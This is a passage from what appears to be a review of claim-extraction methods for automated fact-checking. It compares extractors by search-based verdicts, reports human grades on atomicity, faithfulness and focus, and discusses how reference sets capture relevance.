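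With Google as the search engine, 80.6 percent of Claimify's claims had an acceptable result, compared with 78.2 to 78.4 percent for the other three extractors. With Bing, the range was 78.6 to 80.5 percent, and Claimify's lead over VeriScore was no longer statistically significant.

The test measures something fact-checkers care about, but the score no longer depends only on the extractor. A failed search or a mistake by the model that reads the evidence can change a verdict. The expanded claim may also lose support because it has too much context, as Gunjal and Durrett found, in which case the original was the better claim. When neither version is supported, as happened for about a tenth of claims, the result counts as acceptable even if the original was very vague. Running the same claim through the system twice would show how often verdicts change for reasons unrelated to context.

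Judging claims by their verdicts can also favour the wrong kind of claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trained one version of its extractor with a reward for correct verdicts and formatting, but none for claim quality. On biographical sentences like those used in training, the average number of claims fell from 2.00 to 1.49 and verdict F1 rose from 67 to 73. On a different dataset, the average fell from 5.05 to 3.40 and F1 fell from 69 to 65. The extractor had apparently learned to produce claims that suited one checker on one kind of text, which is a risk for any evaluation that depends on a particular checker.

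### Relevance

The human grades from Ullrich and colleagues show most clearly what a reference set adds. GPT-4 Turbo and the Mistral model trained on FEVERFact got almost the same grades on the four reference-free criteria but very different grades on focus, which requires a reference set.

| | Atomicity | Fluency | Decontextualisation | Faithfulness | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
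| Mistral, trained | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Reference claims come only from the middle sentence. This rule is arbitrary, which makes the comparison more informative, because a judge could not infer from the passage that claims from the other two sentences were unwanted. A claim can follow from the source, stand alone and state a single fact, and still be of no use to the person who asked for it.

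Reference-free methods can include relevance when someone can state what makes a claim relevant. A judge told about the middle sentence could easily have enforced the rule. *Distill and Align Decomposition* has a checklist item for whether each claim is relevant to the user's question, and Niwa and colleagues' labels for main and secondary claims show that people can apply such a standard consistently. Element-level coverage includes one such selection rule by penalising unverifiable content, but it treats all verifiable elements as equally worth extracting.

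Many users can recognise the claims they want more easily than they can describe them. A political editor may skip a dozen checkable statements in a speech and pick the one that matters that week, for reasons that aren't in any prompt. Finding out whether an extractor makes the same choices requires comparing its claims with ones the editor has picked.
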